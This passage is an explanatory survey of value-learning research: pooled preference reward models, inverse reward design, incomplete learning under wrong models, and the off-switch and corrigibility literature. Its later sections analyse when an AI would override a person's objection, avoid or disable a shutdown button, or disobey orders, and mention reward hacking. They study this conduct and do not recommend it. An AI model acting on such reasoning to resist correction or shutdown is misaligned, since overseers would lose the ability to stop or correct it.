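This is encouraging because a small share of informative data helped a lot. But 2% can still be many levels. The 2023 replication used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000. Langosco and colleagues also found a case that was harder to fix, in which a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within one corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

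*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for these earlier results and a possible remedy. Training usually aims for high average reward and stops when it gets close enough to the maximum. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in 10,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01% of the average reward, which could easily be small enough for training to stop. The paper proves that training for average reward can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Training to minimise worst-case regret rules this out, because ignoring the coin is a serious failure on the levels where it is not at the end.

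The remedy works only if the training environment can produce those levels. It can't help with kinds of situations the designer never thought to include, which is the problem inverse reward design addresses.

### Whose preferences does a pooled reward express?

An assistant trained on feedback from every situation can still serve some people badly. Suppose Alice's employer uses one assistant for all its staff. Eighty percent of them slightly prefer overnight flights to daytime ones, by 1 point, because they save a working day. The other 20% have a medical condition that makes overnight flights 50 points worse for them. Averaged over all staff, overnight flights are 9.2 points worse.

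If everyone answers truthfully and without mistakes, overnight flights win 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits the usual formula to the pooled answers scores them higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the condition made overnight flights worse by 5,000, the answers and the scores would be the same.

Random mistakes reveal how strong a preference is, but they help little here. With a β of 1, people follow a preference of 1 about 73% of the time and a preference of 50 almost always, so overnight flights still win about 58% of the comparisons. People would follow even a preference of 5 more than 99% of the time, so the answers can hardly distinguish an objection of strength 5 from one of strength 50.

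Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The medical condition is an example. They prove that if people compare randomly chosen pairs of options, a standard reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

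With two options, the Borda count agrees with the majority. With more, the result can depend on what else is in the comparisons. Suppose the assistant also asks about four daytime flights with a stop. Everyone likes these less than the direct daytime flight, but the minority still prefers them to flying overnight. The overnight flight beats each of the five others 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80. The direct daytime flight beats the overnight flight 20% of the time and the other four always, so it scores

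$$\frac{0.2+4\times1}{5}=0.84$$

and now ranks first. The minority gets its way, but only because of which flights the developers happened to include. The majority could reverse the result by lying. If they claimed to prefer the flights with a stop to the direct daytime flight, its score would fall to 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

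Pooling does less harm when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The reward model then ranks the options correctly by average utility. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also don't claim that average utility is always the right target, because it can give a great deal of power to a few people with extreme preferences.

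### Would asking more people help?

What goes wrong depends on whether the feedback under-represents a group or the group really is a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the advice for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

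Suppose 20% of the customers have low incomes and everyone answers according to their own needs. The reward model then scores leaving the grant out about 1.4 higher than including it. If 40% of all applicants have low incomes, a representative sample would reduce this gap to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, but the chatbot would still leave the grant out. Wider sampling would reverse the ranking only if low-income students made up more than half of the sample.

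A better solution in this case is to give the reward model the missing context. If its input includes a student's income, it can learn that low-income students want the information and others don't. But developers often don't record the relevant context, or don't know what it is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards, so the range may stay wide even as more data arrive. A cautious system can then choose the response whose range has the highest low end.

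They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to each comparison. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A standard model trained on the pooled data did so 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. One version of their method reduced the pooled figure to 13.4% by using the low end of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

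The ranges made the model safer only when it used the low end of each one. When it used the average score instead, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time. The method also depends on the disagreement appearing in the data. If no low-income students had answered the questions about the Pell Grant, the model would have produced a narrow range of scores, with no sign that anyone wanted the information.

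## Can a learner infer what its designer left out?

An engineer who doesn't expect her robot to meet lava won't add any to its training maps. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses this situation. Because the engineer wrote the reward function with only grass and dirt in mind, a robot using this method can infer that the function is no guide to lava, though it can't infer that lava is dangerous.

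The method treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice, the engineer, tends to choose a proxy that makes the robot behave well, by her true reward, in the training environment:

$$P(\text{proxy}\mid\text{true reward})\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\times\text{expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training}\big)$$

This is the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice, except that Alice is choosing a reward function instead of an action.

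### Interpreting a grass penalty

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the training map has two routes to the target. One takes 3 steps and crosses a patch of grass, and the other takes 5 steps over dirt. Alice can include or omit a penalty of 5 for grass and a penalty of 10 for lava, so she could write four proxies. She includes the grass penalty and omits the lava one, and the robot takes the dirt route.

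If Alice minds grass, the dirt route is worth −5 to her and the grass route −8. If she doesn't, they are worth −5 and −3. Two of the four proxies lead to each route, so with β at 1 the probability that she writes this particular proxy is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{2e^{-5}+2e^{-8}}\approx0.476\;\text{ if she minds grass, and }\;\frac{e^{-5}}{2e^{-5}+2e^{-3}}\approx0.060\;\text{ if she doesn't.}$$

The likelihood ratio is about 8, so a robot that started at even odds now has odds of about 8 to 1 that she minds grass.

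The training map has no lava, so the lava penalty doesn't affect the robot's route or how much the route is worth to Alice. If the robot initially assigned a 20% probability to the penalty being 10, it still does.

All the evidence about grass comes from the denominators, because the dirt route is worth −5 whether or not Alice minds grass. Only its value relative to the route she could have had instead changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people interpret speech similarly. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all".

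### The cost of considering every alternative

To infer the true reward, the robot inverts the model with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true reward}\mid\text{proxy})\;\propto\;P(\text{true reward})\times\frac{\exp(\beta\times\text{expected true reward in training})}{Z(\text{true reward})}$$

The normalising constant, *Z*, adds up the exponential term for every proxy Alice could have written. This is easy with four proxies, but if she could give each of 50 features one of three weights, there would be about 7 × 10²³ proxies, and the robot would have to plan a route for each.

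Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. They found that it helped to include the candidate true reward in its own sample. This makes sense because no proxy produces behaviour that scores higher on a reward function than the behaviour produced by that function itself, so a small sample without it could make *Z* too low.

The second approximation sums over possible routes instead of possible proxies. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training if it followed the proxy, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert. In the grass example, this gives the same 8 to 1 when β is 1. When β is 2, it gives 64 to 1, while the exact calculation gives 55 to 1.

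### Crossing the lava

The robot now leaves the training map and reaches a place where a 3-step path crosses one cell of lava and a detour takes 7 steps.

| Route | Lava costs nothing (80%) | Lava costs 10 (20%) | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −3 | −13 | −5 | −13 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. It behaves exactly as if it were certain that lava carries a penalty of 2, so its uncertainty doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning. This chooses the route whose lowest possible reward is highest, so their robot would take the detour.

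A robot that maximises expected reward can still be cautious. If it gave a 20% probability to lava carrying a penalty of 100, crossing would be worth −23 on average and the robot would take the detour. With the numbers in the table, crossing is the better choice. The argument for worst-case planning is that these numbers are mostly guesswork when they concern something the designer never considered.

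In practice, the robot considers only the worst case among a finite sample of reward functions from its posterior. If it draws ten, there is an 11% chance that none of them penalises lava. When there are several unfamiliar terrains, the sample is less likely to include a reward function that penalises all of them. For two terrains, each with an independent 20% chance of being costly, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of the ten reward functions penalises both, though there is an 80% chance that each terrain is penalised by at least one of them.

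This matters because the robot can either judge a whole route by the single reward function that rates it lowest, or choose the worst reward function separately for each step. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust, and they suggest this is why.

### The choice of reference point

Worst-case planning also depends on which route the robot uses as a reference. Suppose it scores each route relative to crossing the lava, so that crossing scores 0. The detour scores −4 if lava carries no penalty and +6 if the penalty is 10. Its worst case is −4, so the robot crosses. If the detour is the reference instead, crossing scores +4 or −6, and the robot takes the detour. The robot chooses the reference route unless the other route is better under every reward function in the sample.

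A planner that maximises expected reward doesn't have this problem, because changing the reference point changes the expected score of every route by the same amount.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Using the starting state makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using its behaviour in training makes it fall back on that behaviour. The third roughly adjusts for how much reward is available in the environment under each reward function. Training behaviour worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

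### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, comparing robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with robots that took the proxy literally.

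The experiments began with two proof-of-concept conditions. In one, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, which made it easy to represent a lava penalty. The other tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its proxy reward literally might head for the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor. A robot using inverse reward design accounts for the fact that a proxy relying on the second sensor would have worked just as well in training, so it prefers a target that both sensors identify.

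In two more realistic conditions, the robot had no lava indicator. Instead, each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The simulated designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, the experimenters fitted a linear reward function directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to the labels.

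Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in the proof-of-concept conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The robot had no concept of lava, but many reward functions that fit the training behaviour would penalise the unusual numbers lava produced, so planning for the worst case kept the robot away from it.

The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and it might well label at least one lava cell as a target. With five lava cells labelled at random, the chance of this would be 87%. Inverse reward design also did worse because the behaviour it had to explain was based on the labels, while its reward function had to be linear in the original numbers. A robot that relies on a trained vision system is probably closer to this condition than to the easier ones.

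### Unfamiliar does not mean bad

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that an unfamiliar object is worth 20 and a 20% chance that it is worth −10, it will stay away, although the object is worth 14 on average. It might then never learn the object's actual value, like the pessimistic assistant that avoided self-transfers.

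Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem, and active inverse reward design develops that idea. An online post, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, outlines a project that combines such questions with cautious planning.

The method also fails if the hypothesis space doesn't contain a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that represents each terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. In their illustrations, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Yellow light is red plus green, so if the reward function is a weighted sum of the colour values, a pure yellow target must get the reward of lava plus the reward of grass. Such a function can't penalise both lava and grass while rewarding the target.

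The designer can enlarge the hypothesis space by adding a feature. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes how to do this without starting again. The system recomputes its posterior from all the proxies it has received, with the new feature included. However, this calculation assumes the designer could have used the feature all along. If the feature affected behaviour in an earlier environment, the system may wrongly infer that she deliberately left it out of her proxy.

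### When the designer didn't check

The method relies heavily on the assumption that the proxy worked well in training. Suppose Alice's training map did contain the 3-step path across lava and the 7-step detour, and her proxy, which had no lava penalty, sent the robot across. If the true lava penalty is 10 and β is 1, she would choose such a proxy only 0.25% of the time. If the true penalty is zero, she would choose one 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 400, so the robot's probability that lava carries a penalty falls from 20% to about 0.06%.

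That is the right conclusion if Alice watched the robot cross the lava and was satisfied. But if she never looked, the robot has mistaken an oversight for approval. If she made the same oversight on three such maps and the robot treated them as independent evidence, it would calculate odds of about 250 million to 1 that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and doesn't allow for systematic biases.

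*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. If this were true of Alice's proxy and her training map, knowing what was on the map would not help the robot interpret the proxy. Which assumption is better depends on how much testing the designer did.

The designer may not have written the reward function herself. *RDA* (2026) considers reward design in which a person gives an instruction, such as text or a video, and a system produces the reward function. Inverse reward design would then need a model of how people choose instructions and how the system turns them into reward functions.

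Some proxies clearly fail in the environment they were written for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic controller that maximises the average speed of cars, which it may do by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. A learner that assumed the designer had approved this behaviour would conclude that blocked ramps are acceptable.

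Their method drops the assumption that the proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour. It collects preferences between the behaviour that the proxy produces and that of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. A preference for the reference policy could mean that its reward should be higher or that the other policy's reward should be lower. The method initially favours the second explanation, because reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high, and relaxes this bias in later rounds. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. The preferences came from a simulated person who followed the standard model of noisy choice.

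### What people think goes without saying

People also leave things out because they consider them inevitable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know the city has a metro, so she expects to walk through the centre and across the river. She may want to see both, but has no reason to mention them.

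Inverse reward design can handle this omission if it uses the tourist's idea of the city. On her map every route crosses the river, so she is equally likely to make her request whether or not she cares about the view. But suppose the learner assumes that she knows about the metro. As an invented example, let the metro have a utility of −3 and the walk −5, and let the view add either 5 or nothing for her. If β is 1 and her only alternative was to ask for a route across the river, her request shifts the learner's odds from even to about 19 to 1 against her caring about the view. The learner models how she chooses a request correctly, so the error comes from its assumption about what she thinks the request will lead to.

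Tulli and colleagues' system considers several maps that the user might have in mind. It looks for places on each map that every route to the goal must pass through, and treats them as possible unstated goals. If one route can include all these places, the system asks no questions. Otherwise it asks whether particular places matter, choosing its questions to keep the expected burden of asking low. People must be able to recognise an unstated goal when asked about it, but they don't have to list all such goals in advance.

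### Combining several imperfect goals

Writing one reward function that works everywhere is hard because a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate proxy reward for each environment. It treats each proxy as evidence about a common true reward and combines the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods.

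Ratner and colleagues tested this with people, using a grid world and a robot arm. Compared with writing one reward function for all the environments, the new process took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier. In the grid world, participants were shown the desired behaviour and asked to write a reward function that produced it. The study therefore tested whether people could express a known goal, not whether they would remember everything they cared about. The robot maximised expected reward, which Ratner and colleagues acknowledge ignores its uncertainty.

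Multiplying likelihoods works badly when the learner has misunderstood at least one source and the sources contradict each other as a result. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give an example in which Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheaper ones. Her options are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. Her words favour the 1-hour flight and her past behaviour favours the 9-hour one, but either of the others could be best if she wants a compromise between time and money. They argue that the assistant should keep all these possibilities open and ask her.

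Their main method simulates a mixture of the behaviours that the two reward functions produce, then infers reward functions that would explain the mixture. They prove that following any of the inferred reward functions gives at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals. This limits how badly the robot can do, but the inferred reward functions may not include the true one if both originals are partly wrong. A second version also combines the weights feature by feature, which makes it more likely to include the true reward but gives the robot less guidance about what to do.

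In a cooking example of the trade-off, one reward function strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours avocado toast, and both mildly favour pasta. The robot has enough flour for only one dish. Making dough keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. The first method makes the dough, because neither reward function ranks pasta highest. The second leaves the flour alone, because Alice might want pasta if each reward function overrates the dish it ranks highest.

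*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) takes a related approach, giving less weight to rewards that seem unreliable because several estimates of an action's value disagree or human ratings of it do. In simulations with three synthetic annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. But the method assumes that disagreement increases with the error in the reward, which may not be true if all the annotators overlook lava.

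## Can a learner become too sure to ask or to listen?

An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants can ask her, or try something and see whether she likes it. But questions take up her time and experiments sometimes go badly, so even a well-designed learner stops doing both at some point. If it is still wrong about what she wants when it stops, it may not correct the mistake.

Economists study this in bandit problems, where someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options they choose. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) credit Rothschild (1974), McLennan (1984), and Easley and Kiefer (1988) with drawing attention to the possibility that someone who behaves optimally can end up with incorrect beliefs if experimenting means giving up some payoff. Economists call this incomplete learning.

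Suppose a stay at Alice's usual hotel is worth 0 to her, while a good stay at a new hotel is worth 1 and a bad one −1. If the new hotel suits her, she will enjoy 60% of her stays there. If it doesn't, she will enjoy 40%. Her assistant starts at even odds that the hotel suits her. Each good stay multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each bad one divides them by 1.5.

If the assistant's discount factor is 0.9, its best policy is to give up on the new hotel once bad stays outnumber good ones by two. It then learns nothing more about the hotel and never goes back, although it still thinks there is a 31% chance that the hotel suits her. If the hotel really does suit her, the chance that this happens sooner or later is

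$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2\approx 44\%$$

A more patient assistant, with a discount factor of 0.99, should wait until bad stays outnumber good ones by six. This lowers the chance to about 9%, but no discount factor below 1 lowers it to zero.

### What a question is worth

Asking is often cheaper than experimenting. Suppose the assistant is considering two reward functions and gives the likelier one a probability of *p*. Each decision based on it pays +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The assistant's actions reveal nothing about Alice's values, but for a cost of 0.15 it can ask her a question that settles the matter. (This takes for granted that the assistant doesn't influence her answer.)

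Over *T* decisions, the assistant expects (2*p* − 1)*T* if it never asks, and *T* minus the cost of the question if it asks at the start. So before subtracting the cost, asking gains

$$2(1-p)\,T$$

| Confidence *p* | Decisions *T* | Gain from asking | Worth 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.10 | No |
| 95% | 2 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.10 | No |
| 99.9% | 76 | 0.152 | Barely |

An assistant that doesn't ask before the first decision won't ask later either, because its confidence stays the same while the number of remaining decisions falls.

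This is sensible if the confidence is accurate. Of a thousand assistants that are each 99.9% sure, about one is wrong, and over 50 decisions its user gets −50 instead of +50. The questions needed to prevent that loss of 100 would have taken a total of 150 from the thousand users.

But suppose the assistants are wrong 20% of the time. The average user then gets 30 from an assistant that never asks and 49.85 from one that does. The assistant that never asks gives up almost 20 to save 0.15, because it calculates that the question is worth only 0.10.

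Such overconfidence can easily arise from a wrong model, because the same data that mislead the assistant also make asking seem unnecessary. When Alice often picked the first flight on the list out of haste, her assistant put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference after 50 choices. At those odds, the question is worth asking only if more than 360 decisions lie ahead. After 100 choices, it is worth asking only if more than 1.7 million do.

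### When experience confirms a mistake

More experiments don't always help a learner with a wrong model. By Berk's theorem, such a learner tends to settle on the hypotheses that best predict its data, but if it also acts, its actions determine which data it sees.

Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium for this case. A single learner is in equilibrium when its behaviour is optimal given its beliefs and it assigns probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data this behaviour produces. They measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, giving more weight to actions the learner takes more often. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into one of these equilibria.

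One of their examples concerns an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent, so the one after a very poor performance is usually better, whatever the instructor says. But he assumes that each performance would match the last if he said nothing. He mostly criticises poor performances, and since the next one is usually better, he concludes that criticism works. He also concludes that praise does harm.

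He wants the next performance to be as good as possible, but undeserved criticism or praise hurts his reputation. Suppose performances have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harm to his reputation is twice the performance's distance from 0. In equilibrium, he criticises every performance below about 0.88, which is 81% of them. He believes that criticism adds 0.33 to the next performance and that praise subtracts 1.43, though neither has any effect. Praise looks even worse because he praises only outstanding performances, which are followed by especially large drops.

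An assistant that upgrades Alice's hotel after every bad stay could make the same mistake. Her next stay would usually be better even without the upgrade, but the assistant might conclude that she cares a lot about upgrades. Unlike the assistant that gave up on the new hotel, the instructor keeps trying both options. He stays wrong because none of his hypotheses allows for this kind of chance variation.

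### Learners that never settle

A learner's behaviour may never settle. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling. In this popular method, the learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior before each decision and acts as if it were true, so it occasionally acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely.

Their main illustration is a seller who doesn't know how price affects sales. In a version with invented numbers, she considers two hypotheses. Under "weak demand", she sells 8 minus the price in units, so the best price is 4. Under "strong demand", she sells 12 minus the price, so the best price is 6. Both hypotheses may be wrong about how much customers care about price.

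| Price | Sales if demand is weak | Sales if demand is strong | Actual sales if customers care less about price | Actual sales if customers care more about price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

If customers care less about price than the seller thinks, sales at each price support the hypothesis that led her to charge it. At a price of 4, average sales are 5.5, which is closer to the 4 that "weak demand" predicts than to the "strong demand" prediction. At a price of 6, average sales are 4.5, which is closer to the 6 that "strong demand" predicts than to the "weak demand" prediction. The seller eventually settles on one price permanently, and early luck determines which, so she may end up charging 4, which earns 22 on average, instead of 6, which earns 27.

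If customers care more about price than she thinks, her sales at each price are evidence against the hypothesis that led her to charge it. Whenever she becomes fairly sure that demand is strong, she charges 6, sells only 3 and starts to doubt it. Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases the posterior never settles, however much data she collects. In this example, she charges each price half the time in the long run and earns 23 on average, whereas always charging 4 would earn 28.

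If one hypothesis fits the data better whatever the learner does, the posterior settles on it. When there are many hypotheses, Dai and colleagues expect learners to more often settle on one, or switch among a few, than switch among all of them.

A learner's behaviour can be predictable even if it never settles. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the share of time a learner spends on each action can converge even when the actions keep changing. They also give examples in which the shares don't converge either.

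A learner that can replace its whole model may still get stuck on a wrong one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a decision-maker who switches to a rival model once the rival has explained the data better by a set factor. Some wrong models can survive against every possible rival, including the true model. Such a model must lead to behaviour whose results it predicts perfectly, and the decision-maker must have some chance of reaching that behaviour and sticking to it.

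Ba gives the example of an investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market. She stays out of it, so she sees no returns of her own that could contradict her belief. An extremely optimistic investor buys in and gradually learns how the market really behaves.

The decision-maker is guaranteed to have some chance of keeping the wrong model only if their initial beliefs are firm enough. With a more open prior, some rival model will replace it. But adding unlimited rivals doesn't solve the problem, because one may fit the data better by chance and replace even the true model.

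### A prior that rules out experiments

A learner can also stay wrong even when its hypothesis space contains the truth. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy, including bad ones.

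They take an arbitrary policy and add an environment that punishes any departure from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the agent's ordinary beliefs predict. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The prior gives the punishing environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2, so the agent's probability for the punishing environment is

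$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.1, this is about 91%. While the agent obeys the policy, both possibilities predict the same observations, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the 91% never changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can expect at most about 0.09 from departing, which is the 9% chance that the ordinary beliefs are right multiplied by the maximum reward. So it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

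An assistant with a similar prior might be 91% sure that Alice would dismiss it forever if it asked her a question. It would never ask, so it would never find out that she wouldn't have minded.

Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a prior that causes trouble, and AIXI receives its rewards directly instead of inferring anyone's values. Their result is a reason to check what a learner's prior implies about asking, but it doesn't show that ordinary priors have this defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. An assistant that sometimes asked questions regardless of their expected value would soon learn that Alice doesn't mind. But if the threatened punishment were real, asking would trigger it.

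### When is it worth waiting for permission?

Similar reasoning applies to correction, because an objection from Alice is also evidence about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

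"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always decides correctly, the robot does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has the same objective as the human, so it loses nothing by letting her switch it off if she does so only to stop bad actions.

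Suppose a proposed booking is worth +1 to Alice if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and her assistant thinks it is good with probability *p*. Acting without permission is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. If Alice never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is worth *p*, because she allows every good booking and stops every bad one. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth *p* − 0.1.

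| Probability that the booking is good | Act without permission | Wait, if Alice is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

In this example, the assistant should wait only if it is more likely than Alice to be wrong. If each request also lowers Alice's payoff by 0.15, the assistant should consult even an infallible Alice only when its own chance of being wrong is above 15%.

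Some of these refusals to defer are clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that whether the robot should defer depends on just five statistics.

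Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is more willing to wait but produces less value, and that it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The assistant's willingness to wait depends on its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. An objection called fully updated deference is based on this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which includes the off-switch game.

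Suppose Alice is wrong one time in ten, both when she chooses flights and when she uses the off switch. Her assistant starts at even odds between two hypotheses, then sees two choices that each favour the same one by 9 to 1. The odds for that hypothesis are now 81 to 1, so the assistant's chance of being wrong is about 1.2%, well below Alice's 10%. If she objects to a booking based on that hypothesis, her objection divides the odds by 9. They are still 9 to 1 in favour of going ahead, so the assistant has reason to override her objection even after taking full account of it.

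One reply is that Alice should want this if the odds are accurate, because nine out of ten of her objections in such situations would be mistakes. When the evidence leaves more doubt, the assistant defers. So an assistant with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that it is right as often as it expects to be, keeps deferring to Alice for as long as her judgement is more reliable than its own.

The reply fails when the assistant is overconfident. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that each booking is good, but only 80% of them are. When Alice objects, it calculates a 0.9% chance that she is right, while the real chance is 69%. People want an off switch largely for cases like this, where the assistant has the most reason, by its own calculation, to disable the switch.

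Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might welcome advice about colours, but it is certain about making paperclips, so no objection could make it doubt that goal.

Even a calibrated robot may have reason to disable the switch if it has other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

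### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In the paper's game, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's values. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the reward function makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 or 54 instead.

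Both of those numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty robot chooses the risky plan whatever it learns about her values and whatever she tells it to do. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can't make up for it in the other games, because she never earns more than 2.

A shutdown button partway through the risky plan doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot ignores it. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe plan and press the button if the robot disobeys. She then gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

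But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route. Carey also considers compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. In one version, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward. He recommends making shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

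*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related negative result for agents that maximise expected reward without seeing the full state of the world. In its setting, shutting down earns 0, while states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive proxy reward.

### When disobedience helps

Carey's robot disobeys because of an error, but a learner with a correct model should sometimes disobey too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and uses the orders to infer what the human wants. If the human sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot that acts on the best inference from all her orders does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

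This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

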